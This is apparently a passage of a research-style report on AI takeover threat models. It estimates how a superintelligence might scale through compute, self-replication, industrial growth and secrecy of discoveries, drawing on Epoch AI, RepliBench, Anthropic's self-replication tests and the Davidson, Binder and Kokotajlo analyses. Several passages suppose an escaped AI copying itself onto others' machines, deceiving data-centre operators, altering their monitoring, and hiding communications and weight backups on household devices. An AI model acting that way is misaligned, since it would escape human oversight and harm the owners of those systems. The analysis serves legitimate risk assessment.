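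These figures are for AI at or below human level, and nobody knows how much compute a copy of a superintelligence would need. The first superintelligence might need to reason at enormous length to perform at that level. If each copy took a thousand times as much compute as one of Epoch's digital workers, OpenAI's 2025 hardware would run 7,000 of them. That could still be a formidable workforce, as the leading AI companies together employ only around 10,000 people. The owner could also run fewer copies and let each one think faster, where the hardware allows it. So the system's strength would depend on how fast and how well each copy thinks, as well as on how many there are.

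### When twice the chips do four times the work

A company that doubles its compute can run twice as many copies of its current model. It can also train a better model, which improves every copy. A hospital that wants a hundred better surgeons must train a hundred people, but an AI developer trains the model only once. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and argues that it gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

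The size of the effect depends on a trade-off between training a model and running it. For many tasks, a developer can use more compute to train a model and less to run it, and still get the same performance. For example, it can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which takes more compute in advance but less for each answer. It can also use less compute for training and let the model try each problem several times.

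Let T be the compute for training and I the compute for running copies, which the field calls inference. Suppose that doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in T lets the developer divide I by 10^c without losing any output. Then:

output ∝ I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer doubles its output by doubling the computation it uses for either training or running copies, and quadruples it by doubling both. If c is only 0.5, doubling both multiplies output by about 2.8.

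This would turn any lead in hardware into a larger lead in finished work. If c were 1, a company with three times its rival's compute would produce nine times as much, assuming both used their compute equally well.

But the extra gain comes only after another training run, and chips used for training can't run copies in the meantime. Epoch AI also notes that the trade-off usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and that at some point more training stops improving a model's performance on a given task. A superintelligence already close to the limits of its software might have little left to gain. The formula also measures output without accounting for prices, which would probably fall if four times as much of the same work were for sale.

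### Taking over the world's AI chips

Copying a model doesn't create more compute. Once a system is using all its chips efficiently, it can run another copy only if it stops doing something else or gets more chips. Factories could eventually make more, but within weeks the system could only take over chips that already exist.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI chips at about 16 million H100-equivalents at that date, if new chips take three months to install. The last column below divides that total by each developer's compute, to show how much the developer could multiply its copies if it took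 every other AI chip in the world.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Share of world total | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | 9-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 10% | 10-fold |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 7% | 13-fold |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 6% | 16-fold |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 4% | 26-fold |

These shares are uncertain. Google DeepMind's compute could be between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses. If new chips take six months to install, only 12 million H100-equivalents were installed worldwide, and OpenAI could have increased its compute at most sevenfold.

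Growing from a thousand copies to a billion takes about 20 doublings. A lab that began with a tenth of the world's compute could get a little over three of them by taking all the rest, but it would still need almost 17 more from new chips or better software. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, 17 doublings would take about ten years.

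Improvements in how chips run models shorten the wait somewhat. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Software could improve much faster than that if the more optimistic estimates in the previous section are right. But then the system would be multiplying quickly mainly because it was improving quickly, not because files are easy to copy, so the second premise would depend on the first.

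A tenfold gain might be enough, though, because every chip the leader takes is one that its rivals lose. If OpenAI went from 11 percent of the world's compute to 55 percent, it could run only five times as many copies, but it would go from having an eighth as much compute as everyone else combined to having more than they do. And if c is close to 1, retraining on five times the compute would increase its total output about 25-fold.

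The legal way to get the chips is to rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all the hardware they use, and a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn more per chip than most other tenants, so it could outbid them. Competitors sometimes rent to each other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, from its rival xAI. That single contract covered a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

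Renting everything would be much harder. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone holds roughly a quarter. Google and Meta also have frontier labs, so they would have good reason to refuse a customer that was about to make those labs irrelevant. Prices would also rise as the remaining supply shrank. By May 2026, strong demand had already raised the hourly price of renting an AI chip by about 30 percent since the start of the year.

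Most of the hardware is also in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI compute has gone there since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. A company on good terms with the American government might be able to rent most of the world's chips, but probably not those in China. If the government objected, it could order the chips' owners to cut the company off. They could do this even if the company controlled its software, because they control the buildings and power supply.

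The largest developers are gaining share anyway, though slowly by the standards of a fast takeoff. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute grow it a third faster each year than the world does, reaching 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. Spending has risen quickly enough to make this plausible. The analyst Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

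If this continues, the first superintelligence might start with a much larger share of the world's compute than any developer has today. It would then have less to gain from taking over the rest, since a lab with half the world's compute can only double what it has, but it would also have less need to do so.

### Copies on machines that nobody offered

An AI that had escaped its developer's control might run on other people's computers without a contract or the owners' knowledge. Part of this ability is self-replication, which safety researchers test by checking whether a model can get working copies of itself onto new machines without human help.

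In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested five leading models. *RepliBench* concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but that they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The models still struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running for long periods.

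By October 2026, some models could complete the whole process of self-replication in tests that were easier than real conditions. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, did so, as did stronger models. In one experiment, GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

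Zhou and Freeman were mainly interested in models small enough to run on household devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and think small self-replicating models may be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to take days to double in number. It would also be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

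People disagree about how much this proves. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Nolan quotes a sharper criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ. He pointed out that the target machines required no login, and that the models were launched by the researchers' own software and explicitly instructed to spread. Even with these advantages, he said, the experiment "failed to demonstrate the headline".

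Kurtzer is right about the headline, because no small model completed the process even with this help. But the GLM-5.2 result shows that a freely available model can carry out a long series of steps without a person correcting it, which earlier models were weak at. The result is much weaker evidence about whether models can get past real defences, though a superintelligence would presumably be far better at that than any model tested.

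### From one copy to a million in 60 days

A replicator that doubles every three days would grow from one copy to about a million in 60 days, after 20 doublings. If nothing stopped it, it would reach about a billion 30 days later. But each copy needs somewhere to run, so growth slows as the vulnerable machines fill up. A common model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of places still free. The table compares unlimited growth with growth capped at one million copies.

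| Day | Copies, no limit | Copies, room for 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 45 | 32,768 | about 31,700 |
| 60 | 1.05 million | about 512,000 |
| 75 | 33.6 million | about 971,000 |
| 90 | 1.07 billion | about 999,000 |

For the first six weeks the two columns are almost identical, so early growth would indicate very little about the final number of copies. After that, the number of hosts matters much more than the doubling time. A replicator that doubled every day would fill the same million hosts in about a month, and then it too would have no room to grow. Ten times as many hosts would allow ten times as many copies, and filling them would take only ten more days.

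A group of computers may also hold fewer copies than it seems, because one copy can need several machines. Nolan reports that in one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers ran a Google model with 26 billion weights on a group of 15 TV boxes because no single box had enough memory. The model ran slowly. At 15 boxes per copy, a million copies would need 15 million boxes.

The calculation also leaves out any response from the people who own or maintain the devices. Doubling every three days means growing by about 26 percent a day, so the number of copies would fall if owners and manufacturers cleaned or disconnected a quarter of the infected devices each day. They probably wouldn't come close to that rate in the first weeks, when only a few thousand devices were infected and nobody had noticed. A million devices behaving strangely would attract far more attention. Even then, some owners would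 never find out, and cheap gadgets often go for years without a security update.

### Why a superintelligence would need data centres

A million copies of a small model could do a lot of damage, but they would not amount to a superintelligence. Today's most capable models are already far too large for such devices. Nolan writes that some of them may have more than 5 trillion weights, almost 200 times as many as the model on the 15 TV boxes. At the same number of weights per box, one copy would need about 2,900 boxes. If each box took 20 milliseconds to pass its results to the next over a home internet connection, the copy would produce about one token a minute. A cleverer arrangement might reduce that to a few seconds per token, still far slower than the 40 tokens a second in the Llama example. The copy would also stall whenever someone unplugged one of its boxes, unless spares were available.

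The first superintelligence might be larger still. It would run best in data centres, where thousands of chips sit close together on very fast connections. Zhou and Freeman expect data-centre chips to be an obvious target for self-replicating AI. But these chips are expensive, and their professional operators bill customers by the hour, so they have good reason to look for unpaid use. A superintelligence might deceive them for a while, perhaps by posing as an ordinary customer or by altering the monitoring systems. It would then be competing for the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in the earlier table, or however many existed by then, and a hidden copy could use only as much of a chip as it could take without the operator noticing.

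Better software could weaken this constraint. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so high intelligence doesn't necessarily require a building full of chips. If a superintelligence could shrink itself 200-fold from 5 trillion weights without losing much ability, it would fit on the same devices as the 26-billion-weight model. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how much more efficient AI software could become allows for a reduction that large, although they estimated efficiency in general, not the smallest possible model. Household devices wouldn't be much use for running the system's copies until it had made that improvement.

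It could find other uses for them sooner. A superintelligence running in a few data centres might write a much smaller program, spread it across millions of devices, and use them to gather information, hide its communications or keep a backup of its weights in pieces. The backup would make the superintelligence harder to destroy, because its weights would survive even if someone shut down every data centre it was using. But the backup couldn't think or act until the pieces were reassembled on suitable hardware.

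## Whether it could outgrow the world economy

A superintelligence that had rented or stolen all the chips it could get might still have more built, along with factories, power stations and robots. If its owner's economy then grew much faster than everyone else's, the other economies would eventually be tiny by comparison. Davidson examines this peaceful route to a decisive strategic advantage in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He writes mainly about countries, which already have land, workers and industry, and treats a single company as a harder case. He sets aside whether other governments would use force to prevent it.

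### Why a larger economy could pull away

Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if both grow by 3 percent a year, the American economy will still be about eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks growth could stop being exponential once AI can do both cognitive and physical work. A country today can build more machines, but it can't manufacture people to run them. With capable AI and robots it could, so more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger. He models this with a hyperbolic curve:

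Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the growth rate is k × Y, where Y is the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01 and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
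|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2.0% | 51 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output at year 50, so actual growth must slow down before then. The leader's advantage depends on how far it grows before that slowdown.

The smaller economy follows the same curve, 50 years behind. The leader's clock-time lead, measured in years, never changes, but as growth speeds up, the same lead produces a larger and larger gap in size. In Davidson's milder example, an economy 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 percent a year. If output later doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. But AI companies are only months apart. A six-month lead would give the same 128-fold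 advantage only if output doubled about every 26 days.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and precedent

The model assumes that each country lives entirely off its own resources. But countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, the rest of the world would be the larger economy and would grow faster. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader or its bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

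Davidson thinks a country that led in AI could come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from a quarter to about 73 percent. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at 8 percent, so it is a weak precedent for a quick rise above half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could start from there as a bloc if they stayed together.

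A second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. For example, the most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that lost access to them would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60 percent of world output would still have 60 percent, and with a doubling time of one year it would recover its losses in about 19 months. It could also withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead. The calculation assumes that the losses are about equal. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to a half, its share would drop from 60 percent to 50, and it would no longer produce more than the rest of the world combined.

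Members of a bloc might also worry that some of them will later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who expects this has a reason not to join. Davidson answers that people stage coups despite similar risks, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that AI might make binding promises possible. A single country has less to fear because its government can stop a faction from breaking away, but no country starts with more than half of the world economy without a bloc.

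He considers the basic argument "pretty strong", especially for a trading bloc, but adds that the leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading.

### Claiming the solar system

Davidson also argues, without relying on hyperbolic growth, that a country with a temporary lead could use it to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and nobody owns the rest.

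That would raise the leader's share of the world economy only if it could claim a disproportionate share of the new resources. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of them, particularly if other countries anticipated this and raced to claim their own. But it might get over 90 percent if the first to arrive could keep others out, or if it convinced other countries that it would leave them alone on Earth. Davidson doesn't try to settle which is more likely.

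Even if the solar system were divided in proportion to economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Growth must stop when technology reaches its limits, and the other economies would then catch up with the leader in technology. But if the leader had claimed 90 percent of the solar system while it had 90 percent of world output, the others together would still have only a ninth of its resources. This would take much longer than copying software, because it requires building an industry in space first.

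### One company with a trillion dollars of machinery

A company would start with far less than a country. In Davidson's scenario, it gets a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research first and then buying most of the world's compute. Once AI does most of the world's thinking, the company controls nearly all cognitive labour. To outgrow everyone else, it must also acquire more than half the world's physical capital (factories, machines, buildings and infrastructure) before a competitor builds equally good AI.

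It couldn't simply buy that much. World output is about $100 trillion a year and the stock of physical capital is worth about four times as much, or $400 trillion. Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If its factories and robots can double in number every month, the calculation is

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. With a doubling time of one year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year when human-level AI arrived, and at first he bet against the company.

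### How fast could factories build factories?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots and AI replaced every worker and no other technology improved. Output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. Binder calculated this from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium, and from companion tables of the equipment each industry holds.

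Economies grow much more slowly today because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces things that have worn out. Robots would remove the labour shortage, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would cover its cost in six weeks. His longer series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tests less favourable assumptions. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker took ten times as much compute, the economy's doubling time would rise from 1.2 years to 2.1. Oil is a bigger problem than metals, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

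The existing economy would also need rebuilding, because machinery is about 1 percent of American output but would be 17 percent of the fastest-growing automated economy. In the part of the series on this transition, Binder finds that energy production, which he uses as a rough measure of the whole economy's size, would double in about four years and then double again in about two.

Better production methods could shorten these times. Factories today use a lot of machinery to save on workers, which makes little sense when robots are cheap and machinery is scarce. Binder suggests that a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could be a better model than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. His central estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is that if every industry adapted its methods in this way, the doubling time would be four to eight months, even without new technology.

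Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also estimate that a fully robotic workforce would take about a year to double for the first time. American manufacturing produces about half the value of its physical capital each year, which implies a doubling time of two years, and they shorten this because they expect AI to manage factories better. They think that before robots are good enough, AI could raise physical output about tenfold by coaching human workers, running firms better and freeing office workers for manual jobs. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

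Davidson and Hadshar expect robot production to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs halve after production has doubled a few times, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. They guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually the number of robots might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats do, though robots, unlike these animals, need chip plants to multiply.

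The table shows how long Davidson's company would take to grow its capital from $1 trillion to $400 trillion, with and without such learning.

| Starting doubling time | Constant pace | Pace doubles after every three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.6 months | 3.7 months |
| 4 months | 2.9 years | 15 months |
| 1 year | 8.6 years | 3.7 years |

Learning more than halves the time in every row, but only the row with an initial doubling time of one month meets the nine-month deadline. To meet it with learning, the company would need an initial doubling time of about 2.4 months or less.

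Construction delays make it hard for capital to double every month. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which is unusually fast. Since materials go in throughout construction, they sit for an average of about three months before the factory opens. With monthly doubling, the factories opening today must come from what the economy produced three months ago, when it was an eighth of its present size. Capital would have to produce about 5.5 times its own value every month, compared with half its value per year in American manufacturing. If the delay fell to two weeks, capital would need to produce only its own value each month. Monthly doubling therefore requires much faster building, or machines that can reproduce without anything like a modern factory.

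At the slower rates, a lead of a few months has only modest effects. If two economies start at the same size and both double every year, the one that starts six months earlier will be 41 percent larger. Binder points out that a two-year head start would give it four times the other's production.

### Could six months be enough?

Davidson later became more optimistic about the company's chances. In a note added to the Forethought paper, he says the calculation should start when the software intelligence explosion ends, rather than when human-level AI arrives. By then, the company would have far more capable AI and more time to experiment with robots. Its deadline also makes more sense from that point, because a competitor may stay behind while the company's software is improving quickly but can catch up once improvement slows.

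In later discussion of the paper, Davidson suggested a scenario in which a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and an initial doubling time of one month, which then shortens. At a constant growth rate, the company would have only $16 trillion after six months. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings of capital, the company would pass $400 trillion in about four months. If that took five doublings, it would pass $400 trillion in just under six months. Davidson still thought the company would probably not outgrow the world economy.

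Its target may also be too high, because much of the world's capital can't be used to make machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts American fixed assets at about $50 trillion, mostly in sectors such as housing, shops and health care. If only a tenth of the world's $400 trillion could contribute to industrial growth, the company would need three fewer doublings, which would save three months if it doubled every month or three years if it doubled every year.

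Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, thinks outgrowing the world economy would be considerably easier. In the same discussion, he argued that a small country such as Israel could do it with a six-month lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it, and that a company might too. He expects the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader would already be running advanced robot factories while its rivals were converting their first ones. If progress were a hundred times faster than normal, six months would equal 50 years of normal progress. The company could sell drugs, software, films and advice, and spend the income on raw materials and labour until its robots could supply everything themselves.

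He also gave a more extreme scenario a 5 to 50 percent chance. In it, superintelligent systems work out most of the theory in advance, run a few well-chosen experiments in thousands of rented laboratories, and build tiny self-replicating machines within three months. This would avoid most of the delays in building ordinary factories. But Binder's tables don't cover such machines, and nobody has built one, so the estimate is largely guesswork.

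Davidson's main reply was that existing companies could hold out for a better deal. ASML keeps some of its knowledge on machines without internet access and some in its employees' heads, and its suppliers took years to make the equipment in its factories, so it could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the next company to build a superintelligence. If many suppliers could do the same, they would take a large share of the gains, and the leader might grow enormously without outgrowing everyone else. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. A superintelligence could plausibly do any one of these, but doing all of them across the chip industry within six months is much harder.

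### Why many economists expect much less

Most economists think AI will add at most a few percentage points to annual growth. Benjamin Jones explained his scepticism in a review of Davidson's earlier report, from 2021, on whether AI could raise growth to 30 percent a year. At that rate output doubles about every two and a half years. Jones wrote that each doubling would require new equipment, and that people whose businesses or skills lost their value would resist. Research would still have to wait for experiments, some of which need machines as large as a particle collider.

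Jones put most weight on bottlenecks. Farming has become so productive that a single combine harvester in Illinois once harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. But food became cheap as a result, and agriculture fell from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. People now spend most of their money on things that have improved more slowly, and those increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent.

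Davidson got a fourfold increase from the same thought experiment. In the usual formula, output rises by a factor of (1/s)^m, where s is the share of tasks that AI can't do and m is larger when tasks can more easily substitute for one another. Davidson's m is 2, while Jones's result implies about 0.6. The gap widens as AI takes over more tasks. With one task in 20 left for humans, output would rise nearly sixfold on Jones's figure and 400-fold on Davidson's. Binder adds that the workers freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the last one, which would allow output to grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

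In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated the American economy from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times. One scenario assumed that AI agents could fully replace workers and researchers, and that safety problems and transition costs would not get in the way. Growth in that scenario averaged 5.8 percent a year, with a median of 4.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. At the median rate, output takes about 15 years to double. Growth was explosive in some runs, and a few ended with economies orders of magnitude larger. The result depended mostly on how many agents could run on a given amount of compute and how much of its output society invested in compute. Some runs had less than one agent for every ten people. A superintelligence would fit the explosive runs if it needed little compute, but might not if it needed vast amounts.

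*The AI Industrial Explosion* says that people who make the usual forecast of slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. That is a fair reply to forecasts based on the AI of a few years ago. Jones, for instance, doubted that machine learning was close to taking over general cognitive work, which a superintelligence would by definition have done. But a superintelligence might still lack robots, permits or time for experiments. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assesses nine counterarguments and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it also considers high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or how tight the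 physical bottlenecks would be.

Jones's bottlenecks also matter less for dominance than for living standards. GDP values goods at their prices, so an industry that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of GDP while making far more than before. Binder avoids this problem by measuring physical output. A company that could make a thousand times as many chips and drones as anyone else would still have them even if their low price kept GDP growth modest.

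## Whether its discoveries would stay secret or reach rivals

A company that could make a thousand times as many chips and drones as anyone else would lose most of that advantage if other companies learned how to do it. The leader's discoveries help it become a singleton only until rivals get them, after which they work against it. People who claim that a superintelligence would take over because its ideas would spread fast often overlook this. They could still be right about values, since people who adopt the leader's goals may stop being rivals.

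Diffusion is the spread of discoveries from the leader to others by sale, publication, imitation, leaks or theft. The version of the argument's third premise about discoveries requires the leader to make new ones faster than old ones spread to others.

### The debate of 2008

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden growth in ability. Yudkowsky expected it to happen inside one AI, while Hanson expected any such growth to happen across the whole economy.

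Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the main improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He compared it with Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before almost anyone else understood what computers could do for office work. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson explained that a useful tool requires thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

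Hanson also listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large when early wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small when information leaks, when shared standards help competitors use what leaks, and when the winner has to buy from suppliers who share in its gains. Today's form of life seems to have wiped out every other form that arose on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, Hanson thinks mainly because information leaked much more easily by then. He expected AI to resemble farming and industry unless the barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

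Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect written in different languages, even if the AIs run the same code. Trading would be harder still between AIs with different designs. An AI can change its own code much more easily than it can pass the change on to an AI with a different design, so its improvements, and the further improvements they make possible, would stay with the AI that made them. He accepted that AIs could trade some abstract insights. But an AI would have to be capable of AI research to use them, and he expected a runaway takeoff to have begun somewhere before there were many such AIs.

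Hanson replied that most technologies start out in a confusing variety of designs and then converge on a standard. Early motorists, for instance, could choose steam-powered cars. Once a standard forms, groups that share improvements accumulate them, and loners who start from scratch rarely keep up.

About fifteen years later, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared both men's predictions with what had happened and sided with Hanson on this point. Programmers routinely take what one neural network has learned and reuse it in another, and they can sometimes merge two versions of a model by averaging their weights. Several commenters sided with Yudkowsky instead. Averaging works only if the two models share a starting point and some of their early training, and most developers still train each new model from the beginning.

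AI developers exchange methods, and that has been enough to keep their models close in capability, even though the commenters are right that parts of one model are seldom used in another. Most leading models are now variants of one design, the transformer, so a better way of training transformers is useful to nearly every competitor. But if the jump took only weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky expected, rivals would have no time to copy anything. In his later post *How Different AGI Software*, Hanson accepts that a small team can work in secret and that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product, but he adds that such large steps are rare and that most value comes from many small ones.

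### Christiano on small leads

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the 2008 debate as a prelude to a later one, in which Paul Christiano argued for gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build AI almost as good as the first superintelligence before anyone builds the superintelligence. This earlier AI will already have transformed the economy and the world's armies. The first superintelligence would then exist alongside other AIs nearly as capable as itself.

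Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception in history, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology, which suggests that a modest improvement can suddenly make a mind far more powerful. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can, so they are less likely to find such a large gain only at the last step.

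Smooth progress doesn't guarantee small leads, however. Each step is small, but one company could still take a hundred steps in private while its competitors took fifty.

### Kokotajlo's case for a lead of months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, but still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

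He first argues from history that at several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. In 1860, for example, one iron-hulled steamship could have defeated all the best fleets of 1850. Readers disputed some of his examples. One thought that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel if it had arrived in 1910.

If a 30-year lead was once enough, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo thought leads of about a year were already normal for technology projects. He also expected a leader to be able to keep its lead, for two reasons. First, leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years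 after the United States did. Second, a project can survive for years without selling anything, as DeepMind did while losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to answer the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all published discoveries as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets always has more to work with than any other single project, even if the others together discover far more. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery from spreading abroad, but he thinks secrets are much harder to keep in an entire economy than in one AI project.

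Christiano's main reply was that companies let others use their inventions to earn money for further inventions, so a project that sells nothing falls behind. Investors can cover its losses in an ordinary economy, but if the economy is growing explosively, those who could afford the leading project one year might be too poor, relative to everyone else, to afford it three years later. Kokotajlo suggested in reply that a government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project. Another reader thought a company could sell services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine.

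Rising compute costs have since strengthened Christiano's point. If Anthropic's spending on compute keeps quadrupling every year, as You estimates, its compute for the four quarters after September 2026 will cost about $100 billion. A company that stopped selling would need very patient investors, so it is more likely to sell a good model while keeping its best one for internal use.

### How a lead can grow and shrink at once

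In early 2021, Kokotajlo wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that an important step in his argument was wrong. He had thought that a front-runner's lead would probably lengthen during takeoff, but he had confused two kinds of lead. An idea lead is the number of useful discoveries the leader has and the follower lacks. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position.

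He explains the difference with a fuller version of his model. The more ideas a project has access to, the faster it finds new ones. It can hoard a new idea or share it with everyone. Other projects can use a hoarded idea only if they rediscover it.

Suppose first that no project shares its discoveries. The leader has 200 ideas, the follower has 100, and both totals double every three years. After six years the leader has 800 and the follower 400. The leader's advantage has grown from 100 ideas to 400, but the follower is still three years behind, just as the smaller economy in Davidson's model stays a fixed number of years behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows.

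The same number of secret ideas gives a shorter lead if most ideas are public, because the follower advances faster. If the follower gains 10 ideas a year, a leader with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead. If shared progress raises the follower's pace to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

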